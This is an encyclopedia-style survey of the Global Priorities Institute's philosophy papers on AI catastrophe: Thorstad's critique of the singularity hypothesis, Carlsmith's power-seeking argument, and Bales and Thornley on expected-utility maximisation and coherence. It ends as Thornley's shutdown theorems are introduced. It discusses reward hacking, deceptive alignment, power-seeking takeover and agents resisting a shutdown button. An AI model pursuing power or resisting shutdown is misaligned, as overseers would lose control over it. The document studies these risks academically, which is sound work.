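# The Global Priorities Institute's working papers on AI risk and the singularity

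## The institute, its working papers and the two main arguments for AI catastrophe

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 to 2025, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. In its later years, some of its philosophers turned to artificial intelligence, particularly the arguments for expecting advanced AI to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The best-known papers are David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" and "What power-seeking theorems do not show", and Adam Bales's "Will AI avoid exploitation?". Each paper examines whether the reasons given for one step in the case for catastrophe are good enough. If they are not, that argument for catastrophe needs better support, but it doesn't follow that AI is safe.

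### The institute and its funders

GPI opened in early 2018. The University of Oxford's notice on the philosophy faculty's site, *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), is dated 6 April. The university's longer notice, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, names the philosopher Hilary Greaves as the first director and describes the funding. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looks for the most effective uses of charitable money, gave over £2 million. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured several academic posts, including Greaves's, and the investor Shamil Chandaria committed another £1 million.

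In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2,391,333 for GPI over four years. Good Ventures' notice, *Global Priorities Institute* (2023), lists Open Philanthropy's October 2023 grants as £2,395,000 for operating costs and classifies them as work on global catastrophic risks. GPI therefore published criticism of the case for AI catastrophe partly with money from a funder that took such risks seriously.

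The Global Priorities Institute's starting point was longtermism rather than AI. By the end of 2018 its staff had settled on this idea, which is roughly that the most cost-effective ways to do good lie in influencing the very far future. *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* counts 15 full-time researchers working from that starting point. When the economist Eva Vivalt became director in 2023, she wrote that the philosophy and economics teams were still looking into whether they could contribute usefully on AI.

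The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. The history on its website gives no reason for the closure. According to that history, a community of interested researchers will continue many threads of the work.

### What a working paper is, and who read them

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) hosted the series on its *Working papers* page, which describes the papers as draft research articles "by researchers at GPI and elsewhere". Each paper therefore gives its author's view, not the institute's, and may not yet have passed peer review. Many of the drafts later appeared in journals. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) asks what it would mean for AI systems to gain power and humans to lose it. It was number 9 in the 2024 series and had already been accepted by *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

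Two of the three papers discussed here have been published in *Philosophical Studies*. Bales's paper on exploitation came out in 2023, and Thorstad's singularity paper, which was circulating by 2022, came out in 2024. "What power-seeking theorems do not show" was still a working paper on the Global Priorities Institute's final list, so it has had less outside checking than the other two.

Most people working on AI safety do their reading outside philosophy journals, so GPI tried to reach them by posting short summaries on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to help others most. On the forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page, the summary of Bales's paper, from December 2023, has 38 points and no comments. GPI's summary of the singularity paper, from May 2024, has 46 points and 16 comments, and an earlier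 one by a forum user, Noah Varley, has 65 points and 10 comments. These figures are modest next to those for Thorstad's own 2022 post on existential risk pessimism, which has 182 points and 67 comments. Votes are a poor measure of influence, though, and the papers could also reach the field through *Philosophical Studies*, which devoted a special issue to AI safety. The journal also published work by Elliott Thornley, another GPI philosopher, on how to keep AI systems willing to be shut down.

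### How AI became a research area

The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an undated research agenda that cites work from 2023, calls AI "a new focus area for us". Its three topics are catastrophic risk, AI's effect on the course of civilisation, and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might themselves deserve moral consideration. The agenda does not ask readers to accept longtermism first, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify the same concern. It expresses as much interest in careful work that argues against the risks as in work that argues for them. It cites Thorstad's singularity paper as an example of research on how fast AI will improve, and Bales's and Thornley's papers as examples of decision theory applied to future systems. By November 2024, the institute had given AI one of the four sections in its new philosophy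 agenda.

Besides the papers on risk arguments and shutdown, the Global Priorities Institute's list includes a paper by Michael Dale and Bradford Saad on what the evolutionary origins of human values imply for value alignment, and one by Bales on whether it would be wrong to create AI systems that serve willingly. The economists wrote about growth under transformative AI and about using stock prices to measure AI-driven risk.

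Only a few of these papers bear directly on whether to expect a catastrophe. Thorstad's singularity paper is about how capable AI will become and how quickly. Bales's exploitation paper and Thornley's work on shutdown are about whether capable AI will behave as if it is single-mindedly pursuing goals. Thorstad's paper on power-seeking theorems and related work are about whether such an AI would try to take control. If these arguments are correct, they weaken the case for catastrophe at several separate points, and its defenders have to answer each one.

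### From the singularity to a dominant superintelligence

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, set out the two arguments that the papers test. They regard both as unsettled, and they advise readers to take them as aiming at plausibility, not proof. (Bales is, it should be said, a party to one of the disputes they describe.)

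The first argument rests on the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then do the same.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument carefully in three steps. He argues that there will be human-level AI before long, that AI+, which surpasses most humans, will follow soon after, and that AI++, which is far beyond human level, will follow soon after that. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way. He supports the first step by arguing that if evolution, a blind process, could produce human-level intelligence, nothing in principle stops people from producing it too. The second step depends on an extendible method, one that yields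 more intelligent systems when people develop it further. The third depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that thesis. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than tenfold after 25 generations and keeps compounding, which leads to a singularity. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), AI can keep improving AI forever without producing a singularity, because the total gain never reaches 22 percent.

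Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the topic to a wide audience, explains the speed of AI progress using two quantities. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of design effort needed to gain one more unit of machine intelligence. Progress is fast when optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise as the field attracts more money and researchers, and then to rise much faster after the "crossover", when AI systems supply most of the effort. He thinks recalcitrance is likely to stay level or fall, because even if better algorithms are hard to find, developers can add hardware and give systems more content to learn from.

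Bales and colleagues question whether the proportionality thesis makes sense. If design capacity C is proportional to intelligence I, then C = aI for some positive constant a, which requires intelligence to be a quantity that can be multiplied. But we may only be able to rank systems by intelligence, just as we can rank essays without being able to call one 1.4 times as good as another. In that case, the equation has no meaning. They also ask why anyone should think proportionality likelier than diminishing returns, a possibility Chalmers himself considered. Thorstad's objections about growth likewise challenge the proportionality thesis.

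Bales and colleagues point out in reply that the increase can come indirectly, through human engineers who learn something from one system and use it to build another. It can take years of trial and error, and it needs to hold only for enough rounds to reach AI++, not at every level of intelligence. The argument also doesn't have to be about intelligence, because it works for any capability that feeds back into itself. If skill at designing and training deep-learning systems does so, and skill at scientific research rises with it, both could take off together. This last reply seems to me to only partly avoid the worst of the measurement problem, because someone still has to find a scale on which the chosen skill grows in proportion.

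Chalmers divides the defeaters that could stop the process into situational ones, such as disasters or resource limits, and motivational ones, where people or AI systems decline to continue or actively prevent it. According to the survey, neither kind is very reassuring. A disaster severe enough to end AI progress permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself, and military and commercial competition would tend to make any restraint local and temporary unless some body could enforce a permanent worldwide ban.

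A singularity would produce AI systems able to outmatch humanity at strategy, persuasion and weapons design. The danger arises if such a system has goals incompatible with human control, so the argument for catastrophe also depends on a claim about what goals AI systems will have.

### From instrumental convergence to power-seeking

The second argument relies mainly on two theses about goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that arbitrarily high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems could still benefit from money, computers and freedom from interruption, and its intelligence would not by itself lead it to care about people who stood in its way.

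Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, turned these ideas into an explicit argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. In plain words:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.
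2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
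6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The probability of each premise is conditional on the premises before it, so the probabilities multiply, and doubt about any one premise lowers the overall probability. Carlsmith first estimated the overall probability at about 5 percent and later at more than 10 percent.

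The list doesn't mention a singularity. Bales and colleagues describe ways for AI systems to gain power without one. Software is easy to copy, so merely capable systems could become very numerous and cooperate. People might also hand over control because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI run its drones. Someone could therefore accept everything Thorstad says about growth and still find Carlsmith's argument worrying. The two arguments support each other, since a system with a reason to improve itself might start a singularity, and a singularity that humans start might produce a system that seeks power.

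Premise 3 explains why developers would build such a system. The survey illustrates it with two failures from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns a task from reward signals, without instructions on how to do it. In the first, designers chose the wrong reward for a boat racing game. They rewarded the system for points, and it steered in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. In the second, a system learned to pick up shields in a virtual world with monsters. This habit suited only its training, and the system kept picking up shields where there were no monsters and the shields were useless. Neither case involves power-seeking, so they support only the weaker point that designers can fail to get the behaviour they want. Another possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous after deployment.

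The orthogonality thesis has critics too. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept it for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is skill at finding means to ends. But they argue that only a richer intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them, would threaten humanity. A system with this ability, they say, would seek rational and ethical coherence and might drop a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people with this richer intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals. That seems a good reply, because the argument for risk requires only that reflection doesn't guarantee that a system would drop such a goal.

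Ben Goertzel's objection is harder to dismiss. Safety depends on the goals future systems will really have, and human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain those goals. Even if survival and resources help with most conceivable goals, developers may instil goals that aren't typical of them. Bales and colleagues conclude that both sides should say more about which goals are likely. They make the same complaint about Dmitri Gallow, a critic of instrumental convergence who assumes that an AI system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

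Both theses assume that advanced AI will have goals. Carlsmith expects it to because systems that pursue goals are useful, so people will build them on purpose, or training for complex tasks will produce them by accident. Eric Drexler replies that people can build highly capable AI without goals of the relevant kind, and that they should. Others argue from decision theory that a sufficiently advanced system would have to act as an expected utility maximiser to avoid exploitation. Such an agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Bales and Thornley both dispute the inference that advanced systems would have to act this way.

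## Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad started writing about the singularity as a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute and is now at Vanderbilt University. In an October 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said people kept asking him to answer forum posts and chat threads, but he wanted to critique an argument that met academic standards. He said that around 2021 the singularity hypothesis was the only argument for extreme AI risk that did, because Chalmers and Bostrom had both defended it at length.

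In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that AI may come near the human level. He disputes the hypothesis's claims about how fast intelligence would grow after that and for how long.

### A quantity, accelerating growth and a break in history

Thorstad's version of the hypothesis consists of three claims. The first is that the general intelligence of AI systems rises through recursive self-improvement. The second is that this growth accelerates. The third is that it continues until a break in human history, after which humanity's fate depends on machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

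How fast intelligence would grow depends on what "accelerating" means. Exponential growth adds more each year, but its percentage rate stays the same, and it can be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most defenders therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, where the percentage rate rises and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18.

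The growth in intelligence also has to last. Some advocates want a machine at least a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a human, and Chalmers considers a machine that exceeds the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Thorstad uses world population to show that fast growth may not last. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

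### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on the hypothesis's defenders. Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so the hypothesis starts with a low probability. Its defenders need strong evidence to raise that probability, and showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest are found first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips are the closest case to AI. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up only by using far more money and labour. He concedes that AI systems doing research would handle large stocks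 of knowledge better than people do, but says they would still face the harder problems that remain.

Bottlenecks are the third reason. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating power all take time, and any of them could delay the next round of improvement. Bottlenecks limit the pace of growth but don't stop it, and a tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic.

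The fourth reason is physical limits. Engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

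This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites defenders to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and there is now at least one candidate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI models fail at it. That length has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This meets part of Thorstad's challenge, but a steady doubling time is exponential rather than hyperbolic growth.

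### The replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main evidence for his proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence, is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person, with only fairly slightly less design ability, would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis purely in terms of design ability, but it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any.

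These are good objections to the example, but they don't settle whether the thesis is true. Thorstad accepts that it may have held at some moments in the history of AI.

Bostrom gives a more detailed model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (effort) divided by recalcitrance (difficulty). He offers five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad finds it plausible that engineers could simplify an emulated brain, train systems on far more text, or run them on better hardware, but he sees no reason to think the burst of progress from each would last. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI systems might turn their general reasoning to improving themselves. Thorstad says these restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

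Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by also assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on past progress in hardware and software, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that chip capacity isn't intelligence and that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows.

The comparison below, which is this reference's own, shows how much depends on that assumption. Intelligence, I, starts at 1. Total effort is 1 + I, where 1 is the constant effort from people and I is the system's own contribution. The constant k is (ln 2)/18 per month, so that in Bostrom's case intelligence would double every 18 months if people did all the work.

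| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | dI/dt = k·I·(1 + I) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months | infinite at 18 months |
| Constant | dI/dt = k·(1 + I) | 10.5 months | about 161 months | exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = k·(1 + I)/I | 15.4 months | over 2,000 years | linear |

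In all three cases, progress starts out twice as fast as people alone could make it, because the AI system has just doubled the total effort. After that, the percentage growth rate keeps rising in Bostrom's case and falls in the other two. An observer who saw only the initial doubling of speed couldn't tell which case they were in.

### Can growth outrun diminishing returns?

Thorstad's critics mostly accept that ideas get harder to find. In a comment on Noah Varley's EA Forum summary of the 2022 draft, one reader objected that research effort by AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, but also supplies twice as much effort for the next. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take three more years, and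 growth is hyperbolic despite diminishing returns. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much effort, growth slows instead.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar point about the economy in 2023. In standard models of research-driven growth, output can grow hyperbolically even with strongly diminishing returns, if AI can replace people in most useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers.

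Thorstad replied on the forum that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He said they are one of five reasons for doubt, and that defenders still need a strong argument to overcome them. He added that his paper is about intelligence, not the economy, and that economists are mostly sceptical of an economic singularity. The first reply is fair, but it makes the dispute largely empirical. The chip figures show how quickly research got harder but not how much research effort AI would add, and the critics' argument depends on the balance between the two.

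The burden of proof is also in dispute. The same reader pointed to David Roodman's work suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, in which case further hyperbolic growth would hardly be extraordinary. In another forum exchange, Thorstad argued that the fastest growth ever sustained is exponential and that history shows moves from slower to faster modes of growth. He distinguishes accelerated growth, where the rate has jumped, from accelerating growth, where it keeps rising. A critic answered that repeated jumps sound very much like acceleration. That seems right over long enough periods, though a single jump would not count as accelerating growth.

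### A software-driven explosion

Recent discussion has moved towards a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms and training methods while using much the same chips. Thorstad's evidence about transistors and chip plants is weaker against this version. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months, but that significant disagreement remains.

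Bottlenecks still matter, because researchers have to choose experiments and interpret results as well as write code. Thomas Kwa tried to estimate their effect in a July analysis for METR (2026), starting from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If non-coding work took half of researchers' time and strictly limited everything else, faster coding could at most double their code output. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that non-coding work limits output less strictly. In one scenario that fits the figures, coding became at least 23 times faster but researchers became only 2.75 times as productive overall.

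The gain in that scenario is large despite a severe bottleneck. But the inference assumes that the extra code is useful, and a reader pointed out that easier coding may just let people test more ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa also says that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and conclusion.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best test of Thorstad's paper so far comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance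 accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the full case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its authors found most informative.

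Even so, the findings weaken part of Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. He wrote that Bostrom had given no evidence that AI systems would use their reasoning to improve themselves and so speed up progress. There is now evidence that they help to do this, though under human direction. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That poses a difficulty for Thorstad's third reason in the short run, but he allows for fast progress over short distances, and his claim is about growth across many orders of magnitude.

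A twofold speed-up doesn't settle that claim. All three cases in the worked model start with one, including the case that takes over 2,000 years. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, a twofold speed-up could also come from AI making half of the research work instantaneous without speeding up the rest. To support the singularity hypothesis, the speed-up would have to keep growing as AI improved.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines the shape of the trend by comparing how well eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic one, predict later results. Progress sped up on three of the four measures of capability. A pair of straight lines fitted those three best, with models that reason step by step improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. In Thorstad's terms, this is accelerated growth. However, several curves that keep bending upwards also did well,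 so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. METR's later finding may be a second jump in the rate of progress, and a few more would start to look like accelerating growth.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is less cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also stresses that METR saw more than it could publish, so the public figures may understate progress. But extending a recent trend led to wrong forecasts of world population, and the trend here mainly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check.

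Progress on tasks that need judgement is slower. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next round of tests, published on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on remains a human job, it could become the bottleneck Thorstad expects. These results are for current models, though, and may not hold for long.

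Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and the company's position on it changed during 2026. In its public risk report in August, the company described AI as speeding up research markedly, but not doubling its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

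In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statement shows that the company takes further acceleration seriously enough to act on it, but is weak evidence of sustained growth because it is partly a forecast.

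### Arguments for risk that drop the hypothesis

Thorstad welcomes arguments for risk that, like Carlsmith's, don't depend on an intelligence explosion. But he says they face three hurdles that Bostrom's version avoided:

- If AI improves more slowly, rivals and governments have more time to respond, so it is harder to show that one system could take control of the world.
- If AI is less powerful, it is harder to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of this.
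- If the danger is further away, it is harder to show that people should act now, since today's safety methods may not fit future systems and later generations may be better informed and richer.

The third hurdle looks easier to clear than it did in 2024. If research at a leading company has doubled its pace, dangerous systems could arrive fairly soon without a singularity. The first two hurdles depend on what AI systems could and would do with their abilities, which Thorstad discusses in his later work on power-seeking.

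Thorstad introduced the hurdles in the published paper. In his 2022 working paper, he wrote instead that rejecting the singularity hypothesis helps to allay fears of existential risk, at least where those fears rest on Bostrom's argument. In a section on longtermism that he later cut, he also wrote that published estimates of AI risk, such as Toby Ord's 10 percent by 2100, lack a firm scientific basis if they rely on similar reasoning. For the journal, he softened his description of the growth assumptions from "implausible" and deserving "very low credence" to "undersupported" and deserving "low credence". He also added notes on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. He argues that the growth projected from these laws is well short of hyperbolic.

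Some readers still take the paper to say that the case for AI risk fails without a singularity. When one of them objected to this claim, Thorstad answered that arguments based on AI systems' goals need separate treatment. Others have used the paper to criticise effective altruism. A commenter under Varley's summary called the singularity hypothesis the movement's least well-supported common belief.

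Another reader there questioned whether growth has to be sustained, since a few days of explosive improvement might be enough to end human control. Thorstad replied that a short burst would be like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. His reply works as a defence of his definition but does less to answer the worry, because an AI system might need only a modest lead over people to be dangerous.

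In the *Into AI Safety* interview, Thorstad complains about people who now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI reaches human level without accelerating growth or vastly superhuman intelligence. He considers this a different claim that needs its own discussion. He also thinks people often rely on the stronger hypothesis without saying so. Some longtermists argue that humanity faces high risk this century but very low risk afterwards, because advanced AI will protect it. Thorstad says that anyone who thinks AI will have such powers has to explain how it will get them, and that the usual explanation is a singularity.

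## Bales and Thornley on whether AI agents will maximise expected utility

The danger from a capable AI system depends partly on how it makes decisions. Many safety theorists model advanced AI as an expected utility maximiser. If all future systems have to choose this way, theorists can reason about them in advance without knowing how they will work inside. The conclusions tend to be worrying, because instrumental convergence would probably apply to a maximiser with an open-ended goal.

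Expected utility theory extends the way a gambler values a bet. If a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, the bet has an expected value of £3, because 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. The theory replaces money with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and replaces the coin's chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act a is

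EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's confidence that state s is the real one, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state. An agent doesn't have to do this calculation to count as a maximiser. It only has to choose as if it did.

### The argument from exploitation

The usual reason for expecting AI to choose this way is that traders could exploit an agent that didn't. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay £1 for B, £1 for C and £1 to get A back. It is then £3 poorer, and the trader can start again. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, both used such cases, called money pumps, to argue that sophisticated AI would end up with consistent preferences.

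Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument in full for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do cognitive work roughly as well as people. It relies on four axioms about preferences:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
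- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is low enough.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.

Any agent that satisfies all four axioms provably behaves as if it maximises expected utility. The argument adds three premises, all of which Bales rejects: traders can exploit any agent that breaks an axiom, AGI won't be exploitable, and knowing that AGI maximises expected utility would help people predict what it does.

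Continuity is a problem for the premise about traders. Exploitation here means a guaranteed loss, and nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees one for every agent that breaks this axiom. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It will pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. The penny buys some protection in both cases, so it isn't a guaranteed loss, though the behaviour may be odd. An AGI that treated infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave like this, and Bales sees no clear reason why developers would train it not to. Defenders could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and accept a model that rules out less behaviour.

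The case for the next premise is that developers, competition and AI itself will put great effort into making systems competent, and exploitable preferences look incompetent. Bales replies that immunity to exploitation matters less than it seems. A money pump can harm an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. That person could usually turn to fraud or threats instead, which also work on agents with consistent preferences. Company boards that vote by majority can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet companies in fiercely competitive markets still use such boards.

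Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent on consistency could have gone into, say, better financial reasoning, and maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable. An AGI also might not want to make its successors consistent. If an AGI with the circular preferences above built a consistent successor that ranked C above A, the successor would pay to swap A for C, which the original AGI would consider a change for the worse.

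Bales objects to the last premise because expected utility theory fits any behaviour. The agent in the money pump may have wanted B at noon, C at one o'clock and A at two, in which case it paid for outcomes it wanted. A theorist can always assign utility to whatever an agent did and none to anything else. Calling AGI a maximiser therefore doesn't help us predict its behaviour unless we specify what it values. This is also a problem for the other premises, because whether the agent has lost anything depends on how the theorist describes its outcomes.

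The arguments still support a weaker claim, that pressure for competence will probably push AGI towards behaving like a maximiser, mostly in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a real risk. To make predictions from this claim, researchers need evidence about AGI's likely goals, perhaps from current training methods. Bales recommends using several models together, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness, and treating them as "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

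### The dispute over coherence

Defenders of the maximiser model had already moved towards this weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the pressure is real even if it guarantees nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise describes a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence but denies that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms. The remaining disagreement is about how strong the pressure is, which money-pump arguments alone can't settle.

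Another defence appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of AI safety theory developed. A reader of Bales's paper suggested that if you can't exploit an AI, you may do best to model it as a maximiser, whatever it is really like. Similarly, a poor chess player facing a better one can do little more than expect good moves. But this approach works in chess because everyone knows what counts as winning. With AGI, the observer first has to know what the system is trying to achieve, so Bales's objection about unknown utilities applies again. The reader admitted that this made the argument a little circular.

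Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem proves that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a strategy worse than another available to it. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly prove this. The well-known results assume axioms such as completeness and derive expected utility maximisation from them, but they don't prove that agents who break the axioms will follow such strategies.

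Completeness is the axiom he thinks an agent can safely break. Suppose an agent with incomplete preferences has no preference between A and B, or between B and "A minus £1", but prefers A to A minus £1. It could swap A for B and then B for A minus £1, and end up £1 poorer. It can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Since it gave up A to get B, it would then refuse A minus £1 and keep B. The agent can follow this rule without completing its preferences, as long as it remembers its past choices.

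Critics on LessWrong objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky's looser version is that an agent which avoids a given kind of self-defeating behaviour will have a matching kind of consistency. The objection to the title is fair, but the looser version doesn't specify which kinds of behaviour are self-defeating, and the agent with the simple rule seems to avoid self-defeating behaviour. Bales is less convinced of this than Thornley, and suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works when the aim is only to model behaviour.

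One critic asked for a concrete case in which a highly intelligent and useful system would have incomplete preferences. Thornley has since tried to build such a system, for safety reasons.

### Three theorems about the off switch

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that always did what people wanted would meet these requirements, but Thornley doubts that developers can reliably build one.

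In his model, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or try to cause it. The agent might think the chance of a press is 50 percent if it does nothing, 10 percent if it interferes one way and 90 percent if it interferes the other way. Its preferences cover trajectories, which are whole possible "lives" of the agent, and lotteries over them. Thornley proves three theorems:

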